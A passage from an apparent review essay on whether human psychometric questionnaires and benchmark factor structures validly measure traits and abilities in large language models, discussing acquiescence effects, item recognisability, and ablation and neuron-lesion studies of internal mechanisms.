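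A confirmatory factor analysis using the expected structure of the six traits fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI = 0.75). The same analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. The researchers could not analyse GPT-4 Turbo's answers because it gave the same answer to some items every time. For the dark traits, neither GPT-3.5's nor GPT-4's answers shared enough variance to justify a factor analysis.

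Peereboom and colleagues then derived the factors from the data. Most of the human answers grouped by trait, as expected. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait. This looks like a method effect. A test-taker who tends to agree with everything will agree with both "I am tidy" and "I am messy", so the direction of the wording affects the scores more than the trait does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes evidence that the same tendency shifted three LLMs' answers to a Big Five questionnaire by up to 1.5 points.

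Average scores can hide this. If an LLM answers 4 out of 5 to every item, it scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, within the human range of 2.9 to 3.7 that Sühr and colleagues cite. Correlations between traits can also misleadingly suggest that a questionnaire is valid for an LLM. Honesty correlated negatively with all four dark traits in both people and GPT-4, even though GPT-4's answers to the individual items had no sensible structure.

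### Recognising what an item measures

LLMs can also give consistent answers to a questionnaire because its purpose is obvious. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked LLMs which trait or value each item was meant to measure. The LLMs' average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.83 on four questionnaires. It was 0.09 on realistic conversations that people's ratings had linked to the same traits and values.

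The same contrast appeared in the LLMs' own answers. On one personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in an LLM's scores, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance. But when Song and colleagues measured how likely each LLM was to produce various replies to everyday questions, replies linked to the same trait were no more alike than random ones.

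To test whether obvious wording caused the consistency, they rewrote the items. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say. The share of variance that traits accounted for fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a fall in all eight LLMs. On a values questionnaire, the fall was smaller, from 53 to 43 per cent, and could be due to chance.

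A human-like structure in an LLM's answers is therefore weak evidence of human-like traits, since the LLM might only be grouping items by their wording. However, the comparison with realistic conversations is imperfect, because values explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in people's ratings of the replies, compared with 2 per cent by chance, which left little structure for LLMs to reproduce.

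### One component behind 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 different LLMs instead of running one LLM repeatedly. They summarised each questionnaire with one score and ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second for 12.0 per cent. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness, emotional control and the need for certainty all correlated strongly with the first component, although they are meant to measure different things.

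Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that this component partly reflects how readily an LLM claims to have inner experiences. They call it the "Pinocchio dimension". Three lines of evidence support this:

- Items about bodily symptoms and distress tended to correlate positively with the component.
- The researchers asked the LLMs to answer as a typical person would, and picked out the items on which this made the LLMs disagree less. A score based on the LLMs' ordinary answers to those items correlated at 0.86 with the component, though both came from the same answers, so some of the agreement was built in.
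- Three raters who did not know the hypothesis judged 289 items. Items about inner life had a correlation of 0.23 with how strongly the item was tied to the component.

Social desirability was more strongly related to the component, in the opposite direction (−0.39). Together, the six properties that the raters judged explained only 22 per cent of the differences between items, so most of the component's meaning is still unclear. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on the component, so it does not simply separate models by company.

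The 47.1 per cent may also exaggerate how much the questionnaires share. Each questionnaire's score was a weighted sum that emphasised the largest pattern of disagreement between LLMs. If a tendency to deny having feelings was the main source of disagreement on many questionnaires, their scores would have captured that tendency and discarded whatever else the questionnaires measured. No group of people answered all 45 questionnaires, so we don't know whether a human sample would have produced a smaller first component.

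### Why these results do not carry over to benchmarks

Questionnaires and ability benchmarks differ in ways that make it risky to apply findings about one to the other. A questionnaire has no right answers, so a tendency to agree with everything can change every score, but that tendency doesn't help with a mathematics problem that requires a written answer. An LLM that recognises that an item measures agreeableness can also use that to seem agreeable, whereas it still has to solve an algebra problem after recognising what the problem measures.

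Developers also train LLMs to talk about themselves in certain ways, such as not claiming human feelings. This could create a strong factor in questionnaires without affecting how reasoning relates to knowledge. Peereboom and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other traits, and suggest studying cognitive abilities separately.

Tests built for humans still need to be checked when they are given to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, concluded that researchers must adapt human tests of sexism, racism and morality before using them on LLMs. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues more generally that a new kind of test-taker requires new evidence, because validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, as Cronbach and Meehl held.

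### Repeated runs are not a population

Sühr et al. and Peereboom et al. both treated repeated answers from one LLM as if they came from many people, and both acknowledge that this is disputable. If one person took a personality questionnaire 400 times, a factor analysis would show how that person's answers vary between occasions, not how people differ from each other. These two patterns may not match. For example, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

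Peereboom and colleagues reply that even if an LLM is like an individual, honesty should correlate negatively with the dark traits, but in GPT-3.5 the correlation was positive. The typing example shows why the correlation need not be negative.

LLMs' answers also vary less than people's. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which nine LLMs failed to reproduce the variation in human survey answers. Factor analysis depends on variation, so reduced variation alone could make a trait's structure disappear from the results.

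Comparing many different LLMs, as Hou and colleagues and Plisiecki and colleagues did, avoids this problem but again raises the question of what a representative sample of LLMs would be. Sühr and colleagues also leave this question open. A difference in structure between 345 people and 54 LLMs might partly result from which LLMs were available.

### Prompts and formats

A test built for humans can fail to transfer to language models because of its format. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of an LLM's apparent preferences. A researcher who used only one set of labels could have mistaken their effect for a moral view.

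In one *CogBattery* task, LLMs classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 LLMs, 37 always made the same bet, including one that was right 87 per cent of the time. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets as A and B, most LLMs stuck to one letter, whichever amount it stood for, which showed that the task had mostly measured a preference for certain labels rather than the ability to judge one's own accuracy.

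The other example concerns confidence. When LLMs stated how confident they were, their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did (an AUC of 0.57 compared with 0.71). For 41 of the LLMs, the researchers could read the probabilities the models assigned to the two possible answers. These had an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than people's ratings. The two ways of measuring the same models' confidence therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether LLMs are worse than people at telling when they are right.

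A fairer comparison would give people the text version too. If people's scores kept their usual structure in that format but LLMs' scores lacked it, the format alone could not explain the difference.

### Constructs that apply only to people

Some constructs may have no meaning outside the species for which psychologists defined them. Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argues this about tests of linguistic competence, the knowledge of language that underlies what people say. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, but by different means. Likewise, similar sentences from people and LLMs do not imply the same competence. Simonsen accepts tests of how well an LLM performs with language, but not conclusions about its competence in the human sense.

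This objection resembles the opacity explanation, but it changes what a failed test can show. If being human is part of a construct's definition, an LLM cannot have it, and no pattern of scores would count as a discovery about how LLMs work. Anxiety may be such a construct. Lin notes that in people it presupposes a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, neither of which researchers have established in LLMs. Arithmetic skill is different because we can define it by the problems a test-taker can solve, human or not. Working memory is in between. If it means holding information in mind after the information has disappeared, a task that leaves the information on the page does not measure working memory in LLMs or in people.

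Lin proposes to develop "computational analogs" of psychological constructs that would keep a construct's role in a theory but allow different mechanisms. A working-memory analogue might concern how many changing quantities an LLM can keep track of at once, rather than how long it can remember them. Sühr and colleagues go further and want new constructs that describe how LLMs differ from one another, even if these mean nothing for people. They also point out that researchers have an advantage over psychology because they can change an LLM's data, parameters or prompt and see whether its scores change as a proposed construct predicts.

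## Intervening inside the model

Thomson's model shows that scores alone cannot distinguish one general ability from thousands of small skills. Kearns accepts that even a factor model that includes LLM size does not support causal conclusions. If an LLM's parameters are public, researchers can test causes more directly by damaging part of it and seeing which scores fall. If two benchmarks depend on the same ability, damaging whatever supports that ability should lower both scores. The causal account of validity depends on this kind of evidence.

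Suppose damaging one set of parameters lowers an LLM's arithmetic score by 20 points and its grammar score by 1, while damaging another set does the reverse. This pattern, called a double dissociation, suggests that the two skills depend on different parts of the LLM. Damage that lowers both scores is harder to interpret, because the two tests might require the same ability, or the LLM might have become worse at everything, including reading the question.

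### Removing ten abilities one at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used this approach to check whether benchmarks measure what their labels suggest. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as deductive reasoning, spatial reasoning and long-term knowledge. For each ability, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions.
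2. They briefly trained an LLM on one ability's questions to find each parameter's gradient, which is how fast the LLM's error changes as that parameter changes. They then discarded the trained copy.
3. They multiplied each parameter's gradient by its value and ignored the sign. The result estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero.
4. In the original LLM, they set the top 1.024 per cent of the MLP parameters to zero. MLP layers process each word's representation separately, while attention layers move information between words.
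5. They tested the damaged LLM on ten benchmarks and repeated the procedure for the other abilities.

They chose 1.024 per cent after trying values from 0.001 to 4.096 per cent, because it was the smallest that had a clear effect. To compare benchmarks, they divided each fall in accuracy by the LLM's original advantage over guessing:

impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance)

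On a four-option test, a fall from 65 to 61 per cent gives an impact of 4/40, or 0.10. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta:

| Benchmark | Ability the label suggests | Its impact and rank among the ten | Ability with the largest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060, joint sixth | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
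| LogiQA (logic questions) | Deductive reasoning | 0.019, fifth | Temporal and commonsense reasoning (both 0.033) |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026, joint last | Inductive reasoning (0.064) |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | Long-term knowledge | 0.086, fourth | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068, second | Quantitative reasoning (0.069) |

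Only the last benchmark comes close to matching its label. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels can draw on different ones. The largest impact on any benchmark was 0.33, for comprehension of semantic relationships on HumanEval, which makes sense because the model has to understand what a program is supposed to do.

Removing an ability sometimes seemed to help. For example, LogiQA scores rose after long-term knowledge was removed. Kim and colleagues suggest that outside knowledge leads the LLM towards plausible but invalid answers. But the impact was only −0.01, a gain of less than one percentage point on a four-option test, so it could be due to chance.

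### Did the damage remove the right thing?

Kim and colleagues checked the diagnostic questions by asking ten postgraduates and early-career researchers which ability each question tested. The participants chose the intended ability 92 per cent of the time, though only 74 per cent for the least recognisable one. Kim and colleagues also removed the parameters for quantitative reasoning from the MLP layers, which lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77 to 74 per cent, and the LLM still wrote fluently. When they removed the same share of parameters but chose them from all layers, accuracy fell to 9 per cent and the LLM produced repetitive nonsense.

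The check on the questions shows that people recognise the abilities, but an LLM might answer the questions by other means. The method defines each ability by a dataset, so it can bring back the vagueness it was meant to remove. For example, many of the analogy questions have the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and the parameters that matter for them might support that wording rather than analogical reasoning. The diagnostic questions are also all multiple choice. A stronger check would use two independently written sets of questions for each ability, in different formats, and test whether both sets lead to the same parameters.

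The damage may also not be specific to the ability being targeted. In the full table of 100 impacts, about 76 per cent of the variation is between benchmarks and only about 2 per cent is between abilities. Only the remaining 22 per cent could reflect particular benchmarks needing particular abilities, and it includes noise. Most of that 22 per cent comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. On MBPP, another programming benchmark, the ten impacts range only from 0.09 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that programming needs nearly every ability, but a benchmark sensitive to any damage would show the same pattern.

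Other research shows that a little damage can have very general effects. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes critical neurons, or single units in the network, whose removal makes an LLM fail catastrophically. It found only four in two small Llama models. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) separates parameters that matter for three languages from those that matter mainly for one. Removing the shared parameters made the model's text predictions several orders of magnitude worse, while removing the others did more selective damage.

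*Benchmark Profiling* would be more convincing if Kim and colleagues had made a similar separation, first setting aside the parameters that matter for all ten abilities. The paper also needs a comparison with removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters, which they do not report.

Two other problems weaken the results. The profiles of three LLMs had an average similarity of 0.64, which Kim and colleagues compare with a reference line at 0.5. But by their formula, two profiles made of random numbers would typically have a similarity above 0.8, so passing 0.5 is not evidence of agreement. Some published figures also conflict. Removing contextual recall lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent, an impact of 0.33, but the table of impacts gives 0.09. The exact profiles are therefore unreliable, though the mismatches between labels and abilities are still suggestive.

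### Equal scores with different internal measures

Two LLMs with the same score might also produce it differently. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, compared eight open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three internal measures, using 100 general prompts:

- The entropy floor is the lowest average uncertainty about the next word that the LLM reaches as it reads more of a text.
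- The participation ratio measures how evenly the LLM's internal activity is spread over the available dimensions. It uses the same formula as Sha and Zhao's effective dimensionality, divided by the number of dimensions.
- The effective rank is another estimate of how many dimensions the activity uses.

Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on BBH, but Qwen-3B's activity was much more compact. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters scored only 0.2 points apart on IFEval, yet the smaller one was less certain and used more dimensions. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret such differences as distinct internal strategies.

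The measurements don't fully support that interpretation. The prompts were not BBH or IFEval questions, so the differences may be unrelated to how the LLMs solve those benchmarks. Two LLMs could also follow the same steps while spreading their activity over different numbers of dimensions.

The internal measures correlated with scores on three benchmarks at −0.32 to −0.75. Only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant, even before adjusting for the nine tests. Model size also complicates these results, because the entropy floor correlated at −0.85 with the logarithm of size. The rank correlation between the entropy floor and accuracy on TruthfulQA was −0.80, but it weakened to −0.29 after controlling for size. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and recommend interventions as a next step.

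### Separate neurons for language, logic, physics and people

The strongest evidence that LLMs have internal divisions resembling human ones comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study used six open models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than those in *Benchmark Profiling*. Its 46 tasks fell into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

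Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers calculated:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how strongly the neuron's activity affects the LLM's preference for the correct answer. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the questions and influences the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

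They then tested whether these neurons affect other tasks. To test whether the neurons for addition matter for logic, for example, they gave the LLM a logic problem but replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative problem. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not:

| Domain of the neurons | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
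|---|---|---|
| Language (grammar and word meanings) | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning (such as floating and sinking) | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning (such as emotions and goals) | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

These are double dissociations, which nonspecific damage would not produce. The results were statistically significant for three of the four domains, but not for social reasoning. An algorithm also grouped the tasks by their shared neurons, without using the domain labels, and its groups matched the four domains with an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

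Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. But grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts gave an agreement of only 0.39, and tasks in the same domain shared more neurons even after the researchers accounted for prompt similarity. As another check, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that could do the language tasks but failed the rest. In GPT-2, language was separate from reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other.

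However, these controls cover only the prompts. The researchers measured the neurons just before the LLM answered, and tasks in the same domain often have similar kinds of answer, such as numbers in arithmetic or emotions in social reasoning. Some of the shared neurons may therefore help produce a type of answer rather than carry out a type of reasoning.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the alternative question pushes the LLM towards the wrong answer. In one model, this lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.9 points, while setting the neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2. The domains remained separate with both methods. The separation was weaker when the researchers used more neurons. With the top 5 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them.

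### How mechanisms relate to factors

These results don't necessarily conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that human categories were little better than random ones at predicting differences between LLMs' scores, because the categories and the questions differ. Damaging neurons shows what a task depends on inside one LLM, while a factor describes how LLMs differ from one another. Even if every LLM had separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic, a general factor could appear because larger LLMs were better at both.

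Han and colleagues also chose tasks to represent particular domains, whereas ordinary benchmarks often mix several. In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 12 LLMs as they processed texts from 337 public datasets. The texts represented 94 things that benchmarks are meant to measure, grouped into 13 families such as reasoning and safety. The LLMs' activity formed between 4 and 15 clusters, but these matched the 13 families poorly, with agreement of only 0.05 to 0.13. Mathematics, coding and multilingual tasks were often separate from the rest, while reasoning, factuality, social and safety tasks were mixed together.

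If LLMs' internal divisions match human categories on carefully built tasks but not on the labels of ordinary benchmarks, the labels are a likely source of confusion, which favours the vagueness explanation. The comparison is rough because *RepBench*'s clusters come from activity during reading and do not show what the LLMs use to answer questions. Wording may also matter, since a simple comparison of word frequencies matched texts about the same target across datasets 10 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the LLMs' internal activity.

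Other researchers look for features, patterns of activity that may correspond to recognisable concepts. They often do this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an LLM's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) grouped such features into 270 "parcels" and linked the parcels to named capabilities. Correct answers were less likely after suppressing the parcels linked to a capability than after suppressing unrelated ones.

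However, the capabilities and their test data came from existing research, so this method has the same circularity as *Benchmark Profiling*. The features also depend on the researcher's settings. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger autoencoders may learn narrower concepts that combine others, as well as concepts that smaller ones missed. The number of features, like the number of factors, is therefore not a fixed property of an LLM.

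### Changing the training instead

Another way to intervene is to train an LLM on one skill and see whether another improves. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* uses the scores of more than 1,500 LLMs on six benchmarks to infer a causal chain of three factors, in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which affects mathematics. The inference relies on strong assumptions, including that all effects are linear and that the factors relate to the benchmarks in the same way for every base model.

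If the chain is correct, training an LLM to follow instructions should improve its mathematics. The researchers trained three LLMs on about 500 examples of instruction following, and their scores on hard mathematics problems rose. The LLMs may have become better at presenting answers as the benchmark required, rather than better at mathematics. The researchers suggest that some apparent gains in mathematics after training may come from better instruction following. Ruling out a general benefit of extra training would require training the same LLMs on 500 unrelated examples and comparing the results.

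The first link in the chain is less certain, because the first factor changed from general problem-solving to a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions when the researchers added two more base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained. An analysis of scores can therefore suggest a useful experiment even if some of its factors depend on which models are included.

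### What each explanation predicts

Different results would favour different explanations:

| Result of the interventions | Explanation it favours | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms follow human categories, but benchmark factors cut across them | Vagueness | The researchers chose tasks that fit those categories |
| The same mechanisms recur in many LLMs, but follow no human category | Opacity | The tasks share a format or type of answer |
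| No stable mechanism affects the benchmarks on a factor together | Artefact | The factor summarises many small skills, or the methods are too crude |

Thomson's bonds make the last result especially hard to interpret, because removing a few small skills out of thousands would lower every score only slightly. To support the artefact explanation, researchers would also need to show that the factor changes with the sample or the statistical method.

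A more direct test would start with a factor that appears on several leaderboards. Researchers could find the neurons that matter for half of the factor's benchmarks, damage them, and check whether scores on the other half fall more than scores on unrelated benchmarks. They would need to repeat this in several model families and compare the results with those of equally severe damage elsewhere in each model. If the larger drop disappeared whenever the two halves used different answer formats, the factor would probably be a method effect of answer format.

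The computation is manageable for small models. Kim and colleagues needed about 25 minutes on eight graphics processors to rank the parameters for one ability in a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Access is a larger obstacle, because outside researchers cannot examine the parameters of the strongest closed models. Current methods also work best on questions with short answers. Han and colleagues measured neurons only at the point just before the answer, but an LLM makes thousands of choices when it works through a long proof or operates a computer, and different neurons may matter at each one.
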